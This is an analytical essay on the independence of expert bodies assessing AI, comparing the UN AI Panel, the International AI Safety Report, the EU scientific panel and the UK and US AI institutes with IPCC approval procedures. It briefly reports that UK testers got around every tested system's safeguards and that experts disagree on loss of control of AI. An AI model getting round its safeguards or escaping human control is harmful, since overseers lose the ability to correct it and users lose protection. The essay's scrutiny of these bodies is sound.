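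The resolution addresses these problems in one clause, on conflicts of interest. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members have to keep the information up to date. The clause doesn't specify who reads the disclosures, whether the public can see them or what happens when one reveals a serious conflict. Tucker and colleagues objected that no member's declaration had been published, and compared the practices of three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts experts' forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

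As UN "experts on mission", members also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This bars them from taking a foreign ministry's instructions on what to write, but it helps less with the more common problem of an expert who already knows what her employer would like. According to Citizen Portal, members are unpaid, so almost all of them live on a salary from someone else, and an expert can't do the job properly if her employer won't give her time for dozens of meetings.

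### The Panel's donors

The General Assembly gave the UN AI Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, no budget of its own. In the resolution, it asked the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, with the contributions made public "in the interest of full transparency". In its first report (2026), the Panel thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them.

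Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the list gives no amounts. It may technically comply with the resolution, but it doesn't show how much the Panel depends on each donor. A government that paid 70 per cent of the costs could cause a crisis by withdrawing, unlike one that only lent a meeting room.

Spain has an unusually large role in the Panel. It helped lead the negotiations over the founding resolution, offered to host the first in-person meeting, gave support and has one member. Germany and Japan, which are also donors, have two members and one member respectively. These facts do not show that anyone bought a seat, because 34 of the 37 countries with members are not on the list of donors.

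The Omidyar Network Fund, one of the Panel's four donors, belongs to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. The size of the investment is unknown. If the Omidyar Network has kept the shares, this donor would gain from a report that made Anthropic look good. Jaan Tallinn's gifts to METR create the same kind of tie.

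*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The Omidyar Network has also given grants to a website that published criticism of the Panel by Tucker and colleagues, as the website disclosed under their article.

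### Who runs the secretariat

Accounts seem to conflict on where the Panel's secretariat sits. Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to entrust it to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, while Tucker and colleagues place it inside that office. The resolution names no host and asks the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including an AI working group with many member agencies.

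The UN says its digital office, headed by Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The staff list in the Panel's report shows how they divide the work.

| Task | People | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coordination | 1 | Digital office (Gill himself) |
| Coordination and support | 3 | Digital office |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | Digital office |
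| Communications | 3 | Digital office |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), UN human rights office (2), two other UN bodies (1 each) |

The digital office runs the secretariat, although it supplies fewer than half of its 21 staff. States declined to give the office this job in writing, but the Secretary-General gave it the leading role anyway. Oweke's account describes what governments intended, and the account by Tucker and colleagues is closer to what happened.

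This matters most for money and publicity, because the digital office has its own AI policies to promote and its staff raise the Panel's funds and present its work to the press. The UN has partly separated the office from the scientific work. The three people who help with drafting report to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work. The staff list shows no similar arrangement for the nine rapporteurs, who come from agencies with their own interests in AI.

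The ITU has interests of this kind. In July 2026 Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the ITU was convening a commission on AI whose members included the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, is one of the commission's two co-chairs. The ITU had also helped to review applicants to the Panel, including Salesforce's chief scientist. Nobody has shown that it favoured him, but an agency that wants company executives on its commission is not an ideal judge of their employees' applications to the Panel.

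### Deadlines without rules

Governments also set the Panel's timetable. It must present a report each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting first held on 6 and 7 July 2026. When the Panel first met on 3 March, Guterres told it to establish working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment, all within a few months (UN, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

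The Panel's members held more than 60 virtual meetings and one three-day meeting in person, and published their report on 1 July. Ressa said they wrote it in about a month and a half. A cycle of IPCC reports takes six or seven years. Speed is useful in a field where last year's measurements are out of date, and the Panel's figures ran through May. But a short deadline gives more influence to whoever has a draft ready, and it leaves outsiders little time to find mistakes. The Panel described its first report as a basis for later, wider consultation with external experts.

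The Panel also started without rules of procedure. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they kept the resolution vague to get it passed. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out how members handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and make decisions. The July report describes the meetings and the promise not to take instructions, but does not explain how members vote or when they must withdraw from a discussion. The Panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure since.

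Without a published rulebook, scientists gain some freedom, because hostile governments cannot use the rules to obstruct them, as they can in the IPCC. Scientists also have less protection, since a member has no published rule to cite if he wants a colleague to leave the room during a discussion of that colleague's employer.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to present its next annual report in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report*. The General Assembly may then reconsider the Panel's terms of reference during its 82nd session, which begins that September, although the current members' terms run until February 2029. The Panel will need the approval of governments that have had time to judge its first two reports. AI companies have the same leverage over an evaluator who hopes to have their access renewed.

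No government has to endorse the Panel's findings or even reply to them. This protects the report from bargaining but also makes it easy to ignore, particularly for the United States, whose government has the most power over frontier AI and is the least committed to the Panel's work. The United States voted against appointing the people who wrote the report, and by the Panel's figures it has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

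### Nominated advisers and a British host

Governments have less say over the International AI Safety Report, for which they can nominate advisers but not writers. A UK government list of the advisers shows that countries nominate different kinds of people. France and Israel nominated the officials who run their national AI programmes, and Italy nominated a legal expert who works for a government under-secretary. Germany chose the head of a research centre, and India chose Balaraman Ravindran, a professor who now also sits on the UN AI Panel. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, a senior executive at Sony, so government nominations can also bring in people from industry.

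The UK has had more influence on the International AI Safety Report than any other country because it started the report and its AI Security Institute supplies most of the secretariat. The secretariat thanked five UK-based organisations, including the institute itself, for comments on the 2024 interim edition, which the UK government published. A host can have this kind of influence without censoring anything, because its staff naturally consult people they know. The report also depends on one country's willingness to keep funding it.

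TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition, although the UK, China and the European Union supported it. The United States could not force a change in the text by withholding its support, because the writers had full discretion over the content. Fewer people in Washington may have read the report as a result. If the report had needed every government's approval, as an IPCC summary does, the United States could have demanded changes in return for its support.

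### The EU's panel and the case against industry ties

The EU's scientific panel helps the authorities that enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In its call for candidates, the European Commission (2025) listed tasks such as evaluating the capabilities of general-purpose models and advising on which of them pose a systemic risk. A company whose model gets that label has extra legal duties, so a single judgement by the panel can cost it money.

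Before the panel existed, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wrote to the Commission, arguing in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that it should accept only experts who have no conflicts of interest. The Act requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, but it also refers to "actively" managing conflicts. ICCL considers this impossible after years of AI companies funding think tanks and academic research. It quotes David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed" and must be eliminated.

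ICCL's legal argument, the more original part of its letter, is that an AI company that dislikes a decision can challenge it in court by attacking the impartiality of the experts behind it. ICCL cites a March 2024 judgment of the EU's highest court in a pharmaceutical case as an example of a successful challenge. On this view, a court could overturn a scientifically correct decision because one expert had a conflict of interest, so a company would have a reason to welcome that expert's appointment.

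Whether a complete ban is practical depends on what counts as a tie. ICCL expects no shortage of candidates, because the EU and its member states fund excellent academics. But a ban covering any past grant, internship or studentship from a technology company would leave few candidates, at least if European universities resemble the four North American ones that Abdalla and Abdalla studied. A ban on current jobs, shares and grants would leave many more. ICCL sensibly suggests putting anyone excluded on the advisory forum, a separate body that the Act creates for interested parties.

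The EU adopted the stricter principle in its detailed rules. A recital in the regulation that set up its panel (EU, 2025) repeats that the experts should be independent from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Neither Neznamov nor the four members of the UN AI Panel who work for large American companies could join the EU's panel.

Public research money reduces dependence on companies but increases dependence on governments, and ICCL's letter does not cover this second effect. The Commission, which the EU panel advises, selects the panel's members and provides its secretariat. The EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts and lets candidates submit a statement from a national authority vouching for their expertise. Under Article 8, the panel adopts its rules of procedure by majority vote, but the secretariat must propose the rules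 and agree to them. The EU's experts therefore have rules, which the UN's experts lack, but need the Commission's consent to change them.

| | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Chair picks writers, governments nominate advisers | European Commission |
| Who provides the staff | UN digital office and other agencies | Mostly a UK government institute | European Commission |
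| Employees of AI companies | May be members | Take part as reviewers | Barred |
| Who sets the procedure | The Panel's own chairs | UK government's founding rules | Panel and secretariat together |

### State employees in Britain and America

A government has the most direct control over an institute whose staff it employs. A minister can change the institute's name, budget, leadership or priorities without asking an assembly of states.

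In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services, so the department that employs the institute's testers was also seeking help from a company whose models they test.

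The institute still publishes results that are unwelcome to companies. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had examined. There is no sign in this that the new name made it more lenient with developers. The change is more likely to show in the subjects it no longer studies, which are hard to identify from a list of published findings.

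The American institute changed direction more sharply. The Biden administration set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and also told the centre to resist burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

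The centre's work on Chinese AI is the clearest example of a finding that followed a political instruction. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the centre to evaluate how closely Chinese models agreed with Communist Party talking points. About two months later the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found them less capable and less secure than American models, and more likely to repeat misleading Party narratives.

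These results may well be accurate, since DeepSeek operates under Chinese censorship law and others can download its models and repeat the tests. But the US government chose both the subject and one of the measures, much as drug companies choose comparisons that their products are likely to win. The administration did not ask for a test of whether American models repeat the US government's claims.

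The Commerce Department also has power over the companies. In June 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues, it used an export-control directive to compel Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. The government reversed the suspension after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise both decisions because they were made at the executive's discretion, without any statutory process. Whatever part the centre played, it would have contradicted its own department by publicly finding the models safe in June or dangerous in July.

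No public evidence shows that a minister in either country ordered a change to a test result. Such interference would be hard to detect, because the institutes keep testing new models with new methods, and nobody can know what the same staff would have found under a different minister. A finding that embarrassed an institute's own government would be better evidence of independence than one that embarrassed a foreign company.

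## How governments and scientists agree a report's wording

Governments must agree to the wording of some expert reports before publication. The IPCC has worked this way since its first report in 1990, and readers can see what the bargaining changes from its published drafts and from accounts by frustrated authors. Neither of the two international AI reports is negotiated this way, but experts can also soften a text without any government asking them to.

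### From outline to plenary

An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. They can keep subjects out at this stage. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how larger emitters used the outline of the 2014 report to resist any analysis of which countries count as developed or developing.

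The lead authors write the first draft of the chapters. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), they must describe competing views that have significant scientific support and use a set vocabulary for uncertainty. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to review this draft. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight weeks, and each government sends one combined set of comments. After the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

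The Summary for Policymakers goes through a longer process. The working group's co-chairs, the scientists who lead that volume, are responsible for drafting it. Governments comment in writing on the draft and again on its revision, then meet for about five days to approve it line by line. According to Hughes, staff project each passage on a screen while the authors responsible for it sit on the podium and explain the evidence. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether each one fits the underlying chapter. If delegates cannot agree, a smaller group works with the authors outside the main hall and brings back new wording.

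Hughes describes the authors as the designated judges of whether a change is consistent with the report. The written rules give them less power, providing only that the chapters' leading authors "should be consulted". Their power to refuse a sentence therefore depends largely on custom and on governments' reluctance to overrule scientists in front of a hundred other delegations.

This custom has held under pressure. When governments were approving the 2007 report on the physical science, China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the statement that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept those words. At a session in Madrid in 1995, Saudi delegates objected to wording that a small group had agreed on without them. They withdrew one objection when Saudi Arabia would have been the only country named in a footnote.

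Scientists can refuse wording that the evidence does not support, but they cannot make governments keep a sentence. If delegates will not agree to any version of a finding, it is left out, even if it is true and well supported. Line-by-line approval is therefore much better at preventing errors than at preserving findings that governments find uncomfortable.

### What governments can change

The IPCC uses a different form of endorsement for each kind of text.

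| Text | Endorsement | What governments can change |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for Policymakers | Approval, line by line | Any sentence or figure, if the authors find the change consistent with the chapters |
| Longer part of the Synthesis Report, which combines the separate volumes | Adoption, section by section | Passages that they send back to the authors for revision |
| Chapters and Technical Summary | Acceptance as a whole | Nothing of substance, except to match the approved summary |

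Governments can comment on the chapters during the second review, but the lead authors are responsible for the content. Each accepted volume carries a notice that governments have not approved it in detail.

The exception in the last row lets the authors alter a chapter to fit the summary, even though the summary is supposed to reflect the chapter. These alterations should be small, because governments can approve only wording that agrees with the chapters in substance, and the IPCC requires the lead authors to list the changes in writing. A government that wanted to remove a finding from a chapter would have to persuade the authors during the review or keep the subject out of the outline.

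### The 2014 summary on mitigation

The best-documented case of governments removing findings occurred in Berlin in April 2014, when the IPCC's Working Group III, which covers ways of limiting climate change, presented the summary of its report. The full report had 15 chapters and more than 2,000 pages, and the summary was 33 pages long. Government representatives from 107 countries attended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014).

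The draft summary included figures and text showing greenhouse gas emissions for countries grouped by income. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, to follow the Kyoto Protocol, which had set emission targets only for developed countries. Grouping countries by income would draw attention to emerging economies whose emissions were rising fast. A small group met over three days without reaching agreement, and the meeting deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs. It also removed the references pointing readers to that material in the full report.

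Developing countries with growing economies and emissions, which wanted to keep the Kyoto division, raised the main objections. Hughes reports that they said they were concerned negotiators would use the summary in the treaty talks. The public record does not show which of them blocked a compromise, because the Bulletin, which reports on the sessions, does not identify which country said what in the small groups.

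Governments' written comments on the draft show that both sides also had scientific points. China complained that the draft stressed emissions from 2000 to 2010 and neglected longer trends and emissions per person. Someone on the developed countries' side disputed the claim that those countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change, because developing countries had produced 48 per cent of cumulative emissions since 1850. A country's apparent responsibility depends heavily on the starting year and on whether its emissions are divided by its population. The authors could have shown the results of several methods side by side, but governments deleted the subject from the summary.

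Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who shared the main responsibility for drafting the section on international cooperation, describes its approval in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). His team finished its text early on Monday 7 April, after months of revisions in response to governments' comments. The full meeting reached it at about 10 pm on Friday, refused to go through it and gave a small group two hours to produce something acceptable. Governments approved the result at about 3 am.

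By then the group had deleted almost 75 per cent of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the main headings. Stavins said one or two countries could sometimes get a sentence removed. He did not blame any particular country or bloc, because nearly all the delegates treated text that conflicted with their negotiating positions as unacceptable.

The passage on the Kyoto Protocol is an example of the detail at stake. One government had asked the authors to delete a phrase explaining that the Protocol did not directly regulate developing countries' emissions, which had grown rapidly over the past decade. The approved summary says only that the Protocol offers lessons about participation, implementation, flexibility and environmental effectiveness. That sentence is not false, but readers have to look in the chapters to learn what the lessons are.

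Stavins stressed that approval of the summary left all 15 chapters and the Technical Summary completely untouched. Other authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*. One of the working group's co-chairs also discussed the strengths and weaknesses of the process there, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). Governments had removed the material from the document that ministers and journalists were most likely to read, but they had not suppressed the research.

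Stavins wrote the deleted text, so he is not a neutral witness. But he attached to his letter of complaint the versions from before and after the meeting, so readers did not have to rely on his description. In a follow-up post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he added that governments had not questioned the scientific validity of what they cut. The co-chairs replied in IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), where they called his questions relevant and important.

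He attributed this to a conflict of interest. Several, perhaps most, of the officials in the small group were also their countries' climate negotiators, and the IPCC was asking them to approve an assessment of research about their own negotiations. On this view, approval does the most damage when the findings are about governments. A delegate has less at stake in a statement about how fast glaciers are melting than in one about whether the treaty he negotiated has worked.

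### The comments leaked in 2021

Shortly before the Glasgow climate summit in 2021, the BBC reported on more than 32,000 leaked comments on a draft of Working Group III's next report. Governments, companies and other reviewers had sent the comments to the authors, and journalists at Unearthed, which belongs to Greenpeace UK, had obtained them. The BBC said that most government comments were meant to improve the report.

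Some governments asked for much more. An adviser to the Saudi oil ministry wanted the authors to remove phrases about the need for urgent and accelerated action. An Australian official rejected the conclusion that coal-fired power stations had to close, and Australia asked the authors to delete a reference to fossil fuel lobbyists' role in weakening its climate policy. Brazil and Argentina, both large beef producers, objected to passages on the climate benefits of eating less meat.

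These governments got little of what they wanted in the full report, which the IPCC published in April 2022. Its chapters still described organised lobbying by fossil fuel interests and found that diets low in meat and dairy produce lower emissions. The approved summary called accelerated climate action critical to sustainable development. In its scenarios for holding warming to about 1.5°C, coal use typically fell by about 95 per cent by 2050.

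On the other two subjects, the summary was vaguer than the chapters. It left out lobbying, and it referred to "balanced, sustainable healthy diets" where the chapters had compared meat with plants. The leaked requests do not show why, because they concerned an earlier draft of the full report, and governments negotiated the summary separately in 2022. The leak proves that some governments tried to remove findings from the chapters, but they mostly failed, as the chapters show.

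### Ownership against accuracy

Defenders of line-by-line approval argue that governments cannot easily disown a text they have agreed to. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, describe creating a scientifically authoritative and politically legitimate consensus as a core function of the IPCC. They observe that countries usually do not question this consensus in UN climate negotiations, which also work by agreement. Negotiators who agree on the science can spend their time debating what to do.

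This advantage is not guaranteed. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to welcome the report. The text did not change, but agreeing to its wording had not committed these governments to supporting it.

The IPCC also argues that the discussion makes summaries more direct, clear and unambiguous, and some evidence supports this. Hughes finds that most interventions replace words or reorder sentences, and that some make complicated science easier to follow. Delegates can help with this because they know their readers better than most scientists do.

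Approval also gives a say to countries that write little of the report, and governments do not always use it to weaken findings. Fourteen countries supplied 60 per cent of the authors who drafted the summaries in the last two rounds of reports. Caribbean states have few authors, but in the most recent round they often spoke in approval sessions to support the scientists, particularly on the 1.5°C goal and the damage that warming causes.

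Some governments apply more pressure than others, though. The European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions in that round. Most countries that attend send a single delegate, who cannot be in the main hall and a small group at the same time and struggles to stay alert through several nights of talks.

Critics say that government approval weakens findings, sometimes through small additions. In 2022, Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to add the word "unabated" to statements about cutting emissions. "Unabated" fossil fuels are burned without capturing the carbon dioxide, so the word turns a statement about using less oil into one that allows more oil use if the carbon dioxide is captured. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, drawing on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account, reports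 that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia also weakened the message of the summary that governments approved in March 2023.

Individual stories don show what approval does on average, and critics tend to remember the worst sessions. Mach and colleagues, whose 2016 analysis Hughes cites, compared eight summaries from the IPCC's 2007 and 2013–14 reports before and after governments' final review and approval. The text generally grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. Summaries shrank only where the politics were especially sensitive and consensus failed, so the Berlin deletions were unusual.

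Mach and colleagues also tracked every revision of one summary, on the impacts of climate change. Most changes linked to governments' review were made before the final meeting, while the summary's authors were answering written comments. These changes were mainly meant to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes at the meeting focused more on policy relevance, further examples and nuances of expert judgement. The researchers did not find that approval usually reversed the science. But they studied only this summary in such detail, and governments have the most to defend in the one on mitigation.

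A summary's length is also a poor measure of its strength, because governments can lengthen it by adding useful evidence or by obscuring the main point with qualifications. The 2022 summary on mitigation grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it harder to use. A better test would be to have independent experts rate the strength of each claim before and after approval, without knowing which version they were reading.

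### Caution that nobody orders

A text can also become weaker because its authors have to agree with one another. Suppose thirty members of a panel think a danger is likely and ten think it is only possible. All forty can most easily accept a sentence saying the danger is possible, which is true but leaves out the majority's view that it is likely. This can happen without anyone threatening a veto, because tired colleagues tend to settle for wording that ends the argument.

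Consensus can also leave out what experts understand least. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded any future rapid acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because the authors did not think the published research supported an estimate. The summary stated the exclusion, but a politician who planned for 59 centimetres would not have accounted for the worst uncertainty.

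Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, argue that climate scientists as a group lean towards less alarming estimates. They reviewed studies that compared projections with what later happened. For example, satellites measured sea-level rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate had been below 2 millimetres. They also examined how scientists had handled predictions of Arctic ozone loss and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

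Their explanation is that scientists value restraint, scepticism and an unemotional manner, so they ask for more evidence for dramatic claims than for dull ones. A scientist who warns of a disaster that does not arrive may also be ridiculed for years, while few people remember a colleague whose estimate was too low. Public accusations of alarmism make overestimating even riskier for a scientist's reputation, so they can affect reports even if none of the accused scientists backs down.

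The evidence for a general bias toward underprediction is suggestive but limited. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have also overpredicted some effects, though less often, and nobody has checked a random sample of climate predictions against what happened. For example, the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued unchecked. The actual rate has been nearer 0.2°C, partly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than that scenario assumed. An estimate can also turn out too low because the science was immature, even if nobody toned it down.

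Others accuse experts of exaggerating for gain. A frightening result brings press coverage, invitations and perhaps grants, and officials whose careers depend on climate policy may prefer scientists who make the problem look large. Richard Tol, an economist, left the team drafting the IPCC's 2014 summary on climate impacts because he considered it too alarmist. *Stavins and Tol on IPCC WG3* (Curry, 2014) reproduces a call to take the IPCC away from the "climate bureaucracy" and give it to academic authorities. Stavins and Tol both objected to the role of officials, although Stavins did so because he thought they had removed too much.

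The IPCC has published at least one serious exaggeration. Its 2007 report on impacts claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date with no sound scientific basis, and the IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010. The error was in a chapter, not in the summary. It shows that review can miss an alarming mistake, but one error is weak evidence about whether the report as a whole overstates or understates the effects of climate change. Measured outcomes support Brysse and colleagues somewhat more than Tol, at least for the physical effects they studied.

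### Relevant to policy, but without advice

The IPCC's rules also encourage caution by requiring a summary to be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". It can describe what would happen under different policies but cannot recommend one. The rule is reasonable because choosing between higher fuel prices and a warmer climate depends partly on what people value. Climate scientists can estimate how much a carbon tax would reduce emissions, but they have no special authority over people's values.

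The line between a finding and a recommendation is hard to draw, and a delegate who dislikes a finding can call it a recommendation. One government objected to scenarios in the 2014 draft that assumed "all countries of the world begin mitigation immediately". It called the assumption policy-prescriptive because it treated rich and poor countries alike while negotiators were still discussing how to divide the work. The objection was partly fair, since an assumption that sounds technical can favour one side. But a modeller has to assume something about who acts and when, so under a strict reading of the rule almost any scenario would be open to the same objection.

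Authors who expect such objections may leave out a passage before any government sees it. This would be very hard to detect, because the published drafts don't show what authors decided not to write. Authors can reduce the risk by making statements conditional. For example, they can write "To stay below this temperature, emissions must fall by this much," which explains what a government's own goal requires without telling the government to adopt it.

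### How the AI reports settle their wording

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works under a similar rule, and parts of its first report, from July 2026, come close to giving advice. The report says that "concrete next steps" exist to close the gaps it describes, and that each requires sustained investment by governments. It also says that sharing the economic gains fairly depends on further investment in skills and institutions. These sentences present advice as things that good outcomes "require", and they do not tell a minister what to do first.

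The Panel and the International AI Safety Report settle disagreements among their own experts differently. Bengio makes the final decisions on the safety report. Government-nominated advisers can record a dissent in print, but they cannot hold up the report until a sentence they dislike is removed. This is close to what Stavins wanted for the IPCC's section on international cooperation.

The report also includes disagreements in its text. According to its January 2025 edition, experts differed greatly on whether people might lose control of AI systems within several years. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm could be severe. A reader learns more from this than from a compromise such as "loss of control is possible", although the passage doesn't include how many experts held each view.

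Giving the chair the final say protects the text from bargaining but makes it depend more on one person's judgement. Bengio has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI for several years. A chair with strong opinions could make a report more alarming than most of its writers would like, or could understate the risks to avoid seeming to use the report for his own campaign. The right to record a dissent provides some protection against both.

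The UN AI Panel relies on collective agreement. In its report, the panel claims full discretion over the content, calls the result a "broad consensus" and says no member is expected to endorse every point. It also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably intending "unanimous" instead of "unilateral". The disclaimer lets forty people with different specialities publish without having to agree on every sentence. But it does not identify the disputed points, how many members disagreed or why, so a reader cannot tell whether one member doubted a minor statistic or fifteen rejected a main finding.

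That is odd for a body whose mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. Tucker and colleagues complained that the Panel had presented a "smoothed" consensus, and asked it to publish its method for reaching conclusions and handling minority views. They also wanted calibrated language, in which terms have agreed levels of confidence. In IPCC reports, for example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. The Panel warns in its summary that the gap between AI capabilities and the management of risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members who put the chance at 1 per cent and at 60 per cent could both accept "may", so the wording hides the disagreement that a government would most want to know about.

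The Panel's co-chairs spoke more strongly outside the report. In a release from the United Nations (2026), Maria Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. The report's executive summary discusses catastrophe and loss of control but does not make that judgement. Colleagues may have insisted on more cautious wording, or Ressa may have been giving a personal opinion she never proposed for the report. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the drafts.

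Other parts of the report are blunt, which is evidence against the idea that fear of governments shaped it. The report states that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, and warns that this concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" and undermine democratic accountability. If the US and Chinese governments had had to approve those sentences line by line, they would probably have cut them, as governments meeting in Berlin cut the figures on income and emissions.

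Tucker and colleagues also suspected that the report leaned towards alarm. They asked why it gave so much space to the most advanced models and to catastrophic risk, and so little to the harms of AI systems already in use. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members, though they did not question those members' integrity. The report could describe a danger too cautiously and still give it too much space, since members may bargain over sentences without ever reconsidering the list of topics.

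Underestimation is a plausible problem for AI as well. The Panel's report says AI development is outpacing earlier expert assessments, much as sea-level rise outpaced the IPCC's early estimates. But this is only limited evidence that experts are holding back out of caution. Technological progress is hard to predict, so experts can underestimate it without being cautious, and a more capable system does not always do more harm.

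The softening of an AI report's conclusions is therefore suspected but not documented. Tucker and colleagues infer it from the report's even tone and disclaimer, and cite no deleted finding, earlier draft or overruled member. In Berlin, critics had the text from before and after the meeting, an author who described the night of the deletions, and unchanged chapters that showed what had been removed from the summary. The UN AI Panel holds no line-by-line negotiation that anyone could witness, and Tucker and colleagues were still asking it to publish meeting summaries and its replies to expert feedback.

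Without a veto, governments also have less of a stake in the AI reports. *Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* argues that, on global issues, "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". The 2018 dispute over the 1.5°C report suggests that government approval does not guarantee political relevance. An AI panel could still invite governments to comment in writing, publish every comment with the authors' reply, and leave the final wording to the scientists. Governments would have less reason to complain that nobody had consulted them, and readers could see which findings they had tried to change.

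## Dismissal and intimidation of individual experts

Someone who dislikes an expert report but cannot change its wording can try to remove or intimidate the people who wrote it. Climate scientists have faced this for thirty years, and their cases are well documented because most led to published letters, a recorded vote or a public inquiry. The AI cases are more recent, and they are harder to judge because most took place inside companies.

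### Ben Santer and the 1995 IPCC report

Ben Santer, a scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the chapter of the IPCC's 1995 report that assessed whether people were already changing the climate. The report concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence". Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, point out that caveats took up three quarters of the paragraph containing this conclusion. But the IPCC had never made so strong a claim, governments were about to meet in Geneva, and the United States was considering accepting binding emission targets.

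In spring 1996 the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for the oil, car, mining and electricity industries, sent journalists a memo about changes Santer had made to his chapter after governments accepted it at a meeting in Madrid in November 1995. The coalition claimed that the changes had the "obvious political purpose" of removing analysis that would make policymakers cautious about blaming humans (Global Climate Coalition, 1996). In June, Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, repeated the charge in the Wall Street Journal, in *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (1996). He argued that if the IPCC could not follow its own basic procedures, governments should look for more reliable advice (quoted in Physics Today, 1996). Seitz had no part in the report and did not contact Santer before publishing.

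The coalition could discredit the chapter by attacking procedure, without showing that its science was wrong. The complaint had some basis. Santer and forty colleagues replied that the IPCC's rules had required the changes, but Edwards and Schneider found that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after a chapter's acceptance. This concession deserves some weight because Schneider was an ally of Santer who had helped to revise the disputed text in Madrid and had signed Santer's reply.

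Santer still had good reason to think he was doing what governments wanted. The US government had asked in writing for the authors to modify their text after the Madrid discussion, and a co-chair of the working group had authorised the revisions. None of the 96 countries represented in Madrid supported the complaint, and the full IPCC accepted the revised report in Rome that December.

The charge of deception was much weaker than the one about procedure. The scientists replied that the chapter drew the same main conclusion before and after Madrid, and that about a fifth of the published version dealt with uncertainties. Santer had removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. An editorial in Nature called the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but added that the changes might have subtly favoured the report's conclusions.

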